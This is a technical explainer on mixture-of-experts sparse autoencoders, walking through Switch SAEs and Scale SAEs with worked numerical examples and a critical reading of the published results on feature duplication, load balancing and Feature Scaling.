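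An ordinary neural network uses all its weights on every input. A mixture of experts has several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects which ones to run, so the total number of weights can grow without much extra computation per input. The idea dates from 1991 and is now common in language models. For example, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google, has layers with 128 experts and routes each token to eight of them (Bistras and Johnson, 2026, *The Router Already Knows*).

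*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) showed that a router can send each input to just one expert. Researchers had thought it needed at least two, because otherwise there would be nothing to compare. Mudide and colleagues (ICLR 2025) applied the single-expert design to TopK SAEs and called the result a Switch SAE.

### One input through a Switch SAE

A Switch SAE has N experts. Each is a small TopK SAE with its own encoder and decoder but no offsets. In the notation of Mudide and colleagues, with i* for the chosen expert,

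$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{router}}(x-b_{\text{router}})\big), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, p_i(x)$$

$$E_i(x) = W_i^{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_i^{\text{enc}}x), \qquad \hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x-b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}}$$

For each activation vector, the computation goes as follows:

1. Subtract the router's offset and take the dot product with one router vector per expert. This gives each expert a score h_i.
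2. Turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = e^{h_i} / Σ_j e^{h_j}.
3. Send the activation, minus b_pre, to the expert with the highest probability. The other experts do nothing.
4. Score that expert's features, keep the k largest and decode them.
5. Multiply the expert's output by its probability and add b_pre back.

In a made-up example with three experts, the activations have four dimensions, which stand for French, computer code, fiction and being inside quotation marks. All offsets are zero and k = 2. The input is a French word inside quotation marks, x = (2, 0, 0, 1).

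| Expert | Router vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 78.7% |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 10.7% |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 10.7% |

Expert 1 has three features with directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0, 0, −0.8), and each uses the same vector for encoding and decoding. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0.4. TopK keeps the first two, so the expert's output is (2, 0, 0, 1), which matches the input exactly. Multiplying by 0.787 shrinks the output to (1.57, 0, 0, 0.79), which leaves a squared error of 0.23.

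The multiplication makes the reconstruction worse here, but the router needs it to learn. A small change in the router's weights usually doesn't change which expert has the highest probability, so the choice alone gives no gradient. With the multiplication, the error also depends on the probability itself. In the example, the derivative of the squared error with respect to p_1 is −2.13, so training raises p_1. If the router vectors were twice as long, p_1 would be 96.5% and the squared error would be 0.006.

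### The load-balancing loss

A router trained only on reconstruction can come to rely on a few experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) points out that the other experts then get few gradient updates. In an SAE, an expert that the router never chose would be a block of dead features.

Mudide and colleagues follow the usual practice of adding a loss that favours even use of the experts:

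$$L_{\text{aux}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i, \qquad L = L_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,d\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here f_i is the share of the batch that the router sends to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that it gives to expert i. The factor d is included because the reconstruction error also grows with the number of dimensions. With three experts, perfectly even use gives 3 × 3 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 1. If the router sent every input to expert 1, with average probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss would be 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4. The shares f_i come from counting and have no gradient, so training reduces the loss by lowering P_i for overused experts.

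In a language model, this loss stops training from collapsing onto a few experts and spreads the work evenly over the hardware. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these aims can conflict, because the model may work best when some experts handle more of the work than others.

Mudide and colleagues tried values of α from 0.001 to 100 in SAEs with 16 and 32 experts. The reconstruction error stayed between roughly 1,050 and 1,250, and α = 3 gave the lowest error in both cases.

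### Why a shared concept needs several copies

Suppose the next input in the example is code inside quotation marks, (0, 2, 0, 1), and the router sends it to expert 2. Expert 1 already has a feature for quotation marks, but expert 1 doesn't run on this input. Unless expert 2 has such a feature too, the reconstruction will miss the last dimension. Expert 3 needs the same feature for dialogue in a novel. A dense SAE could cover the four concepts with four features, while the Switch SAE needs six, two of which are duplicates.

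A different router wouldn't solve the problem. If one expert handled everything inside quotation marks, it would need features for French, code and fiction, and so would the experts that handled unquoted text. Duplication is avoidable only if the concepts can be divided into groups so that concepts from different groups never occur together. Mudide and colleagues argue that no such division exists.

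Training doesn't discourage these copies either. Only one expert runs at a time, so copies in different experts never compete for the k places. Each copy lowers the error on its own expert's inputs, and the architecture provides no way to merge them.

Using more experts should increase duplication. Suppose 50 concepts are so common that every expert learns a feature for each. In a dictionary of 24,576 features split among 16 experts, these concepts take up 800 features, of which 750 (3% of the dictionary) are redundant. With 128 experts, they take up 6,400 features, of which 6,350 (26%) are redundant. Each of the 128 experts has only 192 features, so more than a quarter of them would represent the common concepts.

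Experts in language models may also learn the same general knowledge as each other, even when they process different tokens, as *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains, and some models reduce this by adding shared experts that run on every token. When Mudide and colleagues posted an early account of the Switch SAE online in July 2024, commenters predicted that common features would appear in every expert, and one suggested keeping one expert always on. Mudide agreed that routing to a single expert would force redundancy, but the published Switch SAE has no shared expert.

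The load-balancing loss may add to the overlap. It can split similar inputs between experts to even out their use, and both experts then need the features for those inputs. In language models, *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) argues that the loss makes experts less distinct. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, compared a model trained with this loss to one that instead balanced its experts by adding an adjustable bias to each expert's routing score. The load-balancing loss made the router vectors nearly three times as similar to one another.

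It's unclear whether this happens in Switch SAEs, because Mudide and colleagues didn't report how the number of duplicates changes with α. They wrote in an early account that the loss improved reconstruction, so any duplicates it causes seem to hurt reconstruction less than the loss otherwise helps it.

### More features or less computation

Mudide and colleagues trained their main SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using text from OpenWebText. Each run had 100,000 steps with 8,192 activation vectors per step, or about 820 million tokens. The dense SAEs had 24,576 features.

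In the FLOP-matched comparison, the Switch SAEs had 2, 4 or 8 experts with 24,576 features each. They had lower MSE and recovered more of the loss than the dense TopK SAE at every sparsity level, and adding experts improved the results. All three reached the error of the fully trained TopK SAE in less than a fifth of the steps. They had up to eight times as many features as the TopK SAE, so they could outperform it even with many duplicates. Xu and colleagues later found that a Switch SAE did not beat even a much narrower TopK SAE.

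In the width-matched comparison, the Switch SAEs divided the 24,576 features among 16 to 128 experts. They had higher MSE and recovered less of the loss than the dense TopK SAE. But on both measures, the version with 16 experts beat an older Gated SAE (which computes separately whether a feature fires and how strongly), and the version with 64 experts beat an older ReLU SAE while using about a sixty-fourth of the computation.

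A separate set of runs with k = 32 varied the size of the SAEs. Switch SAEs often matched the error of dense ones with about a tenth of the training compute, but they needed more features. The gap between the two at equal width narrowed as the SAEs grew, and Mudide and colleagues suggest that it may be imperceptible in very large SAEs. Their largest SAEs had around 100 million parameters, or about 65,000 features on GPT-2 small, so extending this trend to SAEs with millions of features is a long extrapolation.

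The savings are also theoretical so far. A commenter on the early account noticed that the published code appeared to score every expert's features and then discard the ones it didn't need. Mudide replied that a version that ran the experts in parallel was in progress. In the paper, Mudide and colleagues expect the largest speedup from putting each expert on its own GPU.

### How many features are near copies?

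To test whether duplicates explained the worse results at equal width, Mudide and colleagues counted the features with a nearest-neighbour similarity above 0.9. These made up 5 to 10% of the features in Switch SAEs and none in dense TopK SAEs. The share rose with the number of experts, which fits the argument about common concepts, and fell at higher L0. The average nearest-neighbour similarity showed a similar pattern, so the experts also shared many directions that were similar but not near copies.

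Mudide and colleagues don't explain why higher L0 reduces duplication. One possibility is that when only a few features are active per input, each expert mostly learns the most common concepts, which occur in every expert's inputs. With more active features, each expert could also learn concepts specific to its own inputs.

They also compared the experts in pairs. For each feature in expert A, they found the most similar feature in expert B, then averaged these similarities. If the experts were identical, the average would be 1. If they had learned completely separate concepts, it should match the average for two random blocks of features from a dense TopK SAE, which was about 0.2. In a Switch SAE with 16 experts and an L0 of 64, every pair was above 0.2, and therefore more alike than the random blocks. A few pairs were highly similar, but some experts had little in common with most others,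 which suggests that the experts had specialised to some extent.

Mudide and colleagues plotted the encoder vectors of a larger Switch SAE, with about 65,000 features and 8 experts, using t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The vectors mostly clustered by expert, but isolated points around the edge of the map turned out to be tight groups of features from different experts. Unlike Zhang and Wang's "the" and "whose" features, which only write similar directions, the features in these groups also detect nearly the same pattern. A merged feature could probably replace each group with little loss if all the experts had access to it.

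### Attention and feed-forward outputs

The cost of using experts also depends on which activations the SAE reconstructs. These are some of Mudide and colleagues' results for width-matched SAEs with k = 64, where the Switch SAEs have 8 experts:

| Activations | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 98.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
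| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 84.6% | 80.3% | 93.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, feed-forward output | 78.2% | 73.3% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| GPT-2 layer 2, feed-forward output | 99.9% | 99.8% | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 96.1% | 95.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

They conclude that experts do little harm on the residual stream but considerable harm on attention and feed-forward outputs. For explained variance, the contrast is partly due to the residual stream's high starting point. At layer 8 of GPT-2, the unexplained share rises by about a fifth on the residual stream, from 1.1% to 1.3%, and by a little more than a quarter on the attention output, from 15.4% to 19.7%.

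Loss recovered supports their conclusion more clearly. On the layer 8 attention output, the unrecovered share of the loss grows from 6.2% to 15.2%, so the damage to the model's predictions is about two and a half times as large. On the residual stream, it grows only from 0.6% to 0.7%.

### Duplicates explain only part of the gap

Near copies alone probably can't account for the worse reconstruction at equal width. In the table, the Switch SAE on Gemma 2 2B leaves about 15% more variance unexplained than the dense one. Even if as many as 10% of its features were surplus, losing them would raise the error by 15% only if doubling the width cut the error by about 60%, and SAEs improve much more slowly than that.

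Near copies are most common at low L0, yet Mudide and colleagues say width-matched Switch SAEs perform particularly well there. This also suggests that copies are not the main problem. If they were, we would expect these SAEs to perform poorly at low L0.

Missing features could explain the rest. An expert has room for a limited number of features, so it may lack one for a concept that appears in only a few of its inputs, even if another expert has it. This matters less at low L0, because an input needs only its few most important features, and Mudide and colleagues suggest that these tend to be in the same expert. At high L0, an input needs many features, and more of them are likely to be in experts that aren't running. With 128 experts and an L0 of 128, the SAE has to use two thirds of the chosen expert's 192 features on every input, even if some of them don't match it.

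Counting duplicates doesn't detect this problem. A Switch SAE could lower its duplicate count by dropping the copies from most experts, but its reconstructions would get worse.

### Which features have copies?

Automated interpretability gives some indirect evidence of which concepts the experts duplicate. Mudide and colleagues ran the detection test on 1,000 random features from each SAE. FLOP-matched Switch SAEs scored about the same as the dense TopK SAE. For width-matched Switch SAEs, the judge recognised more of the passages where a feature fired, but also more often predicted that a feature would fire on passages where it didn't.

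Mudide and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the experts duplicate frequent features. A feature for a common pattern is easy to describe and recognise, but its description also fits many random passages. A random sample of features from a Switch SAE would contain more of these, because a concept with 16 copies is 16 times as likely to be sampled as a concept with one.

Copies of a feature could also produce false positives because each copy fires on only some of the inputs that contain the concept. Suppose every expert has a feature for quotation marks. The copy in expert 1 fires only on quotation marks that the router sends to expert 1. If its description is "quotation marks", the judge will predict that it fires on passages where another expert's copy fired instead. These predictions count as errors even though the description names the right concept. This effect would also be strongest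 for common concepts, since random passages rarely contain rare ones.

Both explanations fit the idea that common concepts have the most copies. A direct test would compare how often duplicated and other features fire, or add up the activity of all copies of a concept before scoring the description, but Mudide and colleagues did neither.

### What about dead features?

Mudide and colleagues used neither resampling nor AuxK in their Switch SAE experiments, and they didn't compare death rates between Switch and dense SAEs. They used tied initialisation and started b_pre at the geometric median, though, both of which reduce dead features. In their early account, they say that Switch SAEs on larger models may begin to have dead features, and they suggest a modified AuxK as future work.

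Dividing a dictionary into experts could increase or decrease feature death. Each feature competes for the k places only with others in the same expert. With 32 experts and k = 64, it competes with 767 features instead of 24,575, so it is less likely to miss the top k on every input. But it also receives only the inputs that the router sends to its expert, so it has fewer chances to fire and get a gradient.

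Copies of a feature across experts make dead features harder to measure. If a concept appears once in 100,000 tokens and the router spreads it evenly over 128 experts, each copy can fire only about once in 12.8 million tokens. Even if every copy works, each has about a 46% chance of not firing for 10 million tokens, which counts as dead by the usual definition.

Mudide and colleagues don't say that they excluded dead features from the similarity counts, so the share of near copies may be higher among live features. Wang and colleagues found that SAEs trained on attention outputs from Llama-3.1-8B are prone to dead features. If the same is true for GPT-2, some of the Switch SAE's larger losses on attention outputs could come from a difference in dead features instead of duplication.

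## Does using several experts per input reduce duplication?

Mudide and colleagues suggested activating multiple experts as one way to close the gap between Switch SAEs and dense SAEs of the same width. In November 2025, Xu and colleagues tried this in the Scale SAE, a modified Switch SAE whose router activates several experts on each input. The Scale SAE also rescales the encoder weights, using a mechanism called Feature Scaling. The evidence suggests that activating several experts reduces duplication, as expected, but it's much less clear by how much, or whether the Scale SAE is better than an ordinary dense SAE.

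### One input through two experts

The router turns its scores into probabilities p_i over all N experts, as in a Switch SAE, but then activates the e most probable experts instead of only the first. With T for the set of active experts and f_ij for the score of feature j in expert i,

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} f_{ij} & \text{if } f_{ij} \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest scores in all experts in } T \\ 0 & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

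$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i\in T} p_i(x)\,W_i^{\text{dec}}\,z_i$$

Xu and colleagues call the first step global TopK. It selects k features across all the active experts, so one expert may supply most of them and another none. With one active expert (e = 1), the design is essentially a Switch SAE, and with every expert active, it would be close to a dense TopK SAE.

The last section's example had four concepts (French, computer code, fiction and being inside quotation marks), one for each dimension. Suppose there are now four experts, with e = 2 and k = 2, and the input is again a French word inside quotation marks, x = (2, 0, 0, 1).

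| Expert | Router vector | Score | Probability | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 61.0% | Yes |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 8.3% | No |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 8.3% | No |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 22.5% | Yes |

Expert 1 has a feature for French, which scores 2, and another feature that scores 0.4. Expert 4 has a feature for quotation marks, which scores 1, and another that scores 0.8. Global TopK keeps the scores of 2 and 1, one from each expert. The two outputs add up to (2, 0, 0, 1), which matches the input exactly.

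The probabilities then shrink the outputs, so the reconstruction is 0.610 × (2, 0, 0, 0) + 0.225 × (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1.22, 0, 0, 0.22), with a squared error of 1.21. Training can correct this by making the encoder vectors longer, but no single length is right for every input. The quotation feature would need to fire about 4.5 times as strongly on this input, but only 2.7 times as strongly on (1, 0, 0, 1), where the router gives experts 1 and 4 equal probabilities.

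Global TopK also compares the scores before this weighting. If expert 1's second feature had scored 0.9, it would have added 0.55 to the reconstruction, but Global TopK would have kept the quotation feature instead, which added 0.22.

### Why the copies become unnecessary

For code inside quotation marks, (0, 2, 0, 1), the router activates experts 2 and 4, and the same quotation feature fires. Four features are enough for the four concepts, as in a dense SAE, whereas the Switch SAE needed six.

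Running several experts per input also means that training can discourage copies. In a Switch SAE, copies in different experts never run on the same input. In a Scale SAE they sometimes do, and then two of the k active features represent the same direction, taking a place from another feature that could have reduced the error. This effect is strongest between experts that often run together and absent between experts that never do.

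Using two experts per input doesn't fully remove the problem. A line of French dialogue in a novel involves three of the four concepts, so with e = 2 one expert stays inactive and its concept is missing unless the active experts include a copy. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly. A Switch SAE with 32 experts has 32 sets of features to choose from, while activating 2 of 64 experts gives 2,016 sets, 4 of 128 gives about 10.7 million, and 8 of 256 gives about 410 trillion. Xu and colleagues tested the last three versions, each of which scores 768 of its 24,576 features per input.

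### From one expert to sixteen

Xu and colleagues trained models with e = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 active experts. With one expert, reconstruction error was high at every sparsity level and training was unstable. With two, the error was much lower and training was stable. Activating four or eight brought little further improvement. With 16, results got sharply worse when very few features were active. The pattern was the same on ordinary web text and on biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for language models.

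The step from one expert to two probably also doubled the computation. In a related test with the same values of e, Xu and colleagues kept the total number of experts at 64. If they did so here too, the SAE computed activations for 384 features per input with one active expert, 768 with two and 6,144 with 16. But the extra computation is unlikely to fully explain the improvement, because the next two doublings helped little.

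The instability at e = 1 is harder to interpret. Mudide and colleagues trained SAEs of the same total width, with up to 128 experts and one active per input, and reported no instability. Part of the gain from using a second expert may therefore come from the e = 1 model being badly trained.

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) provides a cleaner test, using language models. It compares two small six-layer models that use almost exactly the same computation per token. One activates one of four experts, and the other activates two of eight experts that are half as wide. After 20 million tokens, the average loss over three runs was 5.225 with one active expert and 5.124 with two, and the difference was between 0.100 and 0.105 in every run. Two smaller experts can therefore do better than one large one without extra computation, but these experts were predicting text, so the result may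 not carry over to SAEs.

The problem at e = 16 may come from the probability weights. When only two features are active, at most two of the 16 experts contribute. If the router spread its probability evenly over all 16, each feature would have to fire 16 times as strongly to compensate. Xu and colleagues don't give this explanation, but they found that Feature Scaling almost entirely fixed the problem.

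### Do the experts divide the concepts between them?

Xu and colleagues define redundancy as the share of features with a nearest-neighbour similarity above 0.9. By this measure, the single-expert model was highly redundant and all the models with several active experts were much less so. They also compared features within an expert and between randomly chosen experts. Similarity within experts was high whether one or several experts were active, but similarity between experts was high with one active expert and low with several.

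The low similarity between experts is what we would expect if each concept no longer needed a copy in every expert. The high similarity within experts is less clearly good. Xu and colleagues see it as a sign that each expert is coherent, but near copies waste capacity wherever they are. An expert for plants could reasonably have many moderately similar features, but features that are more than 0.9 similar are redundant by the paper's own definition.

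Dead features may also lower the measured redundancy, because they tend to keep their random, dissimilar directions. Xu and colleagues found even fewer near copies when fewer features were active per input, while Mudide and colleagues found more. An SAE that uses only two or four of its 24,576 features on each input could easily have many dead ones. Xu and colleagues don't report how many features were dead, so it's impossible to tell how much of the pattern dead features explain.

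They then looked at which experts the router activated for 1,500 past-tense verbs. With one active expert, the router spread the verbs widely over the experts. With several active, a small group of experts handled most of the activations.

This fits the explanation of duplication well. If the router can choose two experts for each verb, a single expert can cover past tense for all verbs.

The concentration might also occur because the router favours the same few experts on all text, which Xu and colleagues describe as a common failure of SAEs made of experts. Running the same test on random words would separate the two explanations, but they report it only for the verbs.

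They also found that activations were less concentrated with 16 active experts than with two, four or eight, and suggest that this may explain the worse results at e = 16. Some of this difference in concentration is unavoidable. If the router sent every verb to the same experts, each expert would receive half of the activations with two active experts, but only 6.25% with 16.

A similar problem affects Xu and colleagues' count of the features that pairs of verbs shared. Most pairs shared none, but with several active experts, a second group that did share features became more prominent, particularly above an L0 of 16. They take this as evidence that similar words now use the same features instead of separate copies.

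But tokens can share a feature only if they share an expert, which becomes more likely as e, the number of experts used per token, grows. If a router picked experts at random from 64, two tokens would have an expert in common 1.6% of the time with e = 1, 6.2% with e = 2 and 68% with e = 8. So some of the extra sharing would appear even if the experts had not specialized.

### What eight experts found in "apples"

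The SAE activated eight experts and 32 features for the word "apples" in the sentence "I love apples but hate oranges completely." Xu and colleagues labelled the strongest features by hand, using the five tokens that activated each one most.

| Expert | Feature | Activation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 288 | 17.2 | Plural nouns |
| 0 | 121 | 15.5 | Plants |
| 0 | 86 | 14.4 | Countable nouns |
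| 50 | 46 | 13.7 | Apple/iOS |
| 0 | 232 | 13.7 | Fruits |
| 53 | 9 | 12.9 | No single meaning |
| 50 | 98 | 11.3 | Apple/iOS |
| 61 | 84 | 11.1 | Ending with s |

Several of these features describe the word well, but the two labelled Apple/iOS concern the technology company, which is unrelated to the sentence. These two also seem to duplicate each other, even though they are in the same expert and fire on the same token, where copies compete for places and training should discourage them. Five tokens are too few to show that they are copies, though. One might respond to the company and the other to its software, and Xu and colleagues don't report how similar their vectors are.

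Expert 0 handles grammar as well as plants and fruits, which Xu and colleagues count as imperfect specialisation. In their discussion they attribute the plant and fruit features to other experts, but their own table lists both under expert 0. Such mixtures may be normal. *RouterInterp*, a study of routing in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, presents evidence that an expert in a language model specialises in a collection of narrow, separate features instead of one broad subject. Mixing features in one expert doesn't cause duplication as long as no other expert has to learn the same features.

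The example also comes from an SAE that uses more compute per input than the ones in the main comparison. In the version with 256 experts and eight active, each expert has only 96 features, so none could have a feature numbered 288. The example's numbers fit an SAE with 64 experts of 384 features each. With eight experts active, that SAE would score 3,072 features per input, four times as many as in the main comparison.

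### Beating a dense SAE with 768 features

In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues trained all the SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and matched their FLOPs. The Scale SAE scores 768 features per input, so the dense TopK and Gated SAEs had only 768 features in total. The Scale SAE's error was 37.2% lower than the next-best baseline's at an L0 of 32, 42.0% lower at 64 and 42.5% lower at 128.

These dense SAEs have no more features than GPT-2's activations have dimensions, so they aren't overcomplete. The Scale SAE has 32 times as many features, though it can use only some combinations of them. Its lower error therefore doesn't show how it compares with a dense SAE of 24,576 features, the width that Mudide and colleagues used.

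This version of the Scale SAE also uses about 14% more computation per token than the Switch baseline with its 32 experts, by the formula of Mudide and colleagues. The difference comes from the router, which has 196,608 weights when there are 256 experts. The active experts are so small, with about 1.18 million weights in total, that the router's computation is no longer negligible. Still, the advantage is small next to a 40% reduction in error.

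The Scale SAE did much less well at preserving the model's predictions. Xu and colleagues describe its loss recovered on the biomedical questions as comparable to the TopK SAE's. It was slightly worse at an L0 of 4 or less and better at 8 or more. Loss recovered tends to differ little between good SAEs, so a real gain could look small. Still, an SAE with 24,576 features should clearly beat one with 768.

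The Scale SAE also had the highest automated interpretability scores, with Llama-3 as the judge. This is again unsurprising because the baseline is so small. A dense SAE with 768 features has to cover everything GPT-2 represents at that layer, so many of its features probably respond to several concepts at once.

### Why TopK beats Switch in one paper and loses in the other

The Switch SAE did no better than the dense TopK SAE in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, who blame duplicated features. Mudide and colleagues had found the opposite, also on layer 8 of GPT-2 and also at equal computation. The sizes were very different:

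| | Mudide and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dense TopK SAE | 24,576 | 768 |
| Experts in the Switch SAE | 2, 4 or 8 | 32 |
| Features per expert | 24,576 | 768 |
| Features in the Switch SAE | 49,152 to 196,608 | 24,576 |
| Lower error | Switch | TopK, or about equal |

The width of the dense baseline also sets the size of each expert, and duplication takes up a larger share of a small expert. Suppose 700 concepts are so common that every expert needs a feature for each. An expert with 24,576 features has 23,876 left for concepts specific to its own inputs, so eight such experts cover about 192,000 concepts, nearly eight times as many as the dense SAE. An expert with 768 features has only 68 left, so 32 such experts cover 2,876 concepts, less than four times as many as the dense SAE.

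If there were 768 or more common concepts, all 32 experts could end up as copies of the small dense SAE. Each would have learned from only about 1/32 of the data, and the probability weights would add some error, so the dense SAE could perform better.

However, this explanation requires far more duplication than anyone has measured. In the example with 700 common concepts, 91% of the Switch SAE's features would belong to a group of copies. Mudide and colleagues found only 5 to 10% near copies in Switch SAEs with experts of the same size.

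Their width-matched comparison is also hard to reconcile with the results of Xu and colleagues. Both tested a Switch SAE with 24,576 features in 32 experts, using the same layer, text dataset and number of training steps. In the width-matched comparison, this SAE did only slightly worse than a dense TopK SAE with 24,576 features. In the later experiments by Xu and colleagues, who used it as a baseline, the same design failed to beat a dense TopK SAE with 768 features.

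Both results could be right only if a dense SAE gained almost nothing from 32 times as many features, but Mudide and colleagues' scaling runs showed error falling steadily as dense SAEs grew. It seems more likely that Xu and colleagues' Switch baseline trained badly, which would also fit the instability they saw with one active expert. The small dense baseline makes the Switch SAE look worse than it would at a larger size, but that probably doesn't explain the reversal alone.

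The cause of the poor training is unclear. One difference is that the load-balancing loss of Xu and colleagues lacks the factor d, which would make it 768 times weaker at the same α. This probably matters little, because the error changed by only about a fifth when Mudide and colleagues varied α by a factor of 100,000.

If the Switch baseline was weak, the main comparison overstates the Scale SAE's advantage over a well-trained Switch SAE, though the advantage might still be substantial.

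### The 24% and 99% in the abstract

According to the abstract, the Scale SAE has 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less feature redundancy than existing SAEs made of experts. Neither figure appears elsewhere in the paper or follows from the experiments it describes.

The 24% is lower than we would expect from the main comparison. There, the Scale SAE's error was 37 to 43% below the next-best baseline's at an L0 of 32 to 128. The Switch SAE was no better than that baseline, so the Scale SAE's advantage over it should be at least as large. The advantage was smaller at lower L0, so an average over all sparsity levels might come to 24%, but Xu and colleagues don't show such a calculation.

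The 99% figure presumably comes from counting features with a similarity above 0.9, but the text gives no exact numbers for these. If 5 to 10% of features were near copies to begin with, as Mudide and colleagues found, a 99% reduction would leave only 12 to 25 in the whole dictionary. That is hard to reconcile with the high similarity within experts, unless Xu and colleagues measured that similarity differently.

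Removing duplicates can't account for most of the lower error, just as duplicates explained only part of the Switch SAE's higher error. A more plausible reason is that each input can now use features from several experts, which would also explain why the advantage grows with L0.

Xu and colleagues posted their preprint on 7 November 2025, and no independent replication of the Scale SAE seems to have appeared. Other researchers still compare against the single-expert design. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested an eight-expert Switch SAE on Gemma 2 2B but no version with several active experts.

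Their own method, KronSAE, reduces the encoder's computation without using experts. It computes a smaller set of scores and builds each feature from a pair of them, so a feature can fire only when both of its scores are positive. This cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while lowering explained variance by less than 1%. Every feature remains available on every input, so the design creates no need for duplicate features, but it saves far less computation than a router that skips 31 of 32 experts.

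The most useful missing experiment would compare the Scale SAE with a dense TopK SAE of 24,576 features and a Switch SAE trained with the published code of Mudide and colleagues. It would take little compute. By their formula, training the dense SAE on 820 million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^17 operations, or roughly half an hour on a GPU that performs 100 trillion per second, excluding the time to run GPT-2.

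## What does rescaling the encoder weights change?

The Scale SAE's other new mechanism, Feature Scaling, splits each encoder vector into the average of its expert's encoder vectors and a deviation from that average, then multiplies the deviation by a learned factor. Xu and colleagues report that this lowers the reconstruction error and leaves fewer nearly identical features.

An SAE without the factor could have the same encoder vectors, so any real benefit must come from the factor's effect on training. The drop in near copies is also hard to interpret, because stretching the deviations can make encoder vectors less similar even if the SAE has learned nothing new.

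### Average and deviation

Suppose an expert has m features with encoder vectors w_1, …, w_m. Feature Scaling computes their average and replaces each vector with a stretched version:

$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j, \qquad \hat{w}_j = \bar{w} + (1+\omega)(w_j-\bar{w})$$

The SAE then scores its inputs with the stretched vectors ŵ_j. Training adjusts ω together with the weights. Xu and colleagues write ω without an expert index, so all experts apparently share one value. At ω = 0 the vectors stay the same, and a positive ω moves them further from their average.

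For example, an expert might have two encoder vectors, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their average is (1, 0) and their deviations are (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). With ω = 2, the deviations triple and the vectors become (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3). The cosine similarity falls from 0.98 to 0.83, so the two features no longer count as near copies at the usual threshold of 0.9.

Xu and colleagues call the average the "low-frequency" component and the deviations the "high-frequency" component, by analogy with signal processing. The names are unrelated to how often a feature fires, so a feature that fires on every token can have a large high-frequency component.

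### The original problem in vision transformers

The idea comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a vector. Its attention layers replace each vector with a weighted average of all the patches' vectors, using positive weights. Repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike, an effect called over-smoothing. This may partly explain why very deep vision transformers perform disappointingly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite a 32-layer model that did worse than a 24-layer one.

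Suppose two patches have values 1 and 0, and each puts a weight of 0.7 on itself and 0.3 on the other. After one layer the values are 0.7 and 0.3, and after two they are 0.58 and 0.42. The average stays at 0.5 while the difference shrinks by 60% per layer. The paper proves that repeated attention acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps the constant part of a signal and removes the variation.

The proposed remedy, AttnScale, splits the matrix of attention weights into a uniform average and a remainder, then multiplies the remainder by 1 + ω. Each attention head in each layer has its own ω, which starts at zero. On ImageNet, a standard image classification test, AttnScale raised the accuracy of a 12-layer model from 79.8% to 80.7% with fewer than 100 extra parameters. A related method, FeatScale, rescales the output of the attention layer instead and reached 80.9%. With 24 layers, accuracy rose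 from 80.5% to 81.1% with AttnScale and 81.3% with FeatScale.

Over-smoothing may be less general than this theory suggests. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024) found that four models trained on ImageNet moved towards over-smoothing with depth, but a small model trained on another image dataset became less smooth, and a language model alternated between the two. *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (2023) cites work that found that transformers aren't inherently low-pass filters, and that smoothing depends on the eigenvalues of the attention layers.

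Even where over-smoothing is real, the argument doesn't carry over to an SAE, because an SAE applies its encoder only once and so has no repeated averaging to counteract. Xu and colleagues also average over the encoder vectors of the features in an expert, whereas the original method averages over the patches of an image. The justification for their method therefore has to come mostly from their results rather than from the theory.

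### The same encoders are possible without it

AttnScale can give a vision transformer negative attention weights. In the example with two patches, the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3 deviate from the uniform average of 0.5 by 0.2 and −0.2. Tripling those deviations gives weights of 1.1 and −0.1. Ordinary attention can't produce a negative weight, so no setting of the original model would match these.

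Encoder vectors have no such restriction. Suppose an SAE with Feature Scaling ends up with the stretched vectors ŵ_j. An SAE without it could have ŵ_j as its ordinary encoder vectors, and with the same router and decoder it would give the same output on every input. The reverse is also true. For any target vectors v_j with average v̄, and any ω other than −1, setting

$$w_j = \bar{v} + \frac{v_j-\bar{v}}{1+\omega}$$

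gives ŵ_j = v_j, because the average of the w_j is still v̄. The two designs can therefore represent exactly the same set of encoders, and their lowest possible loss is the same. After training, one can store the stretched vectors and discard ω, so the method costs nothing at run time.

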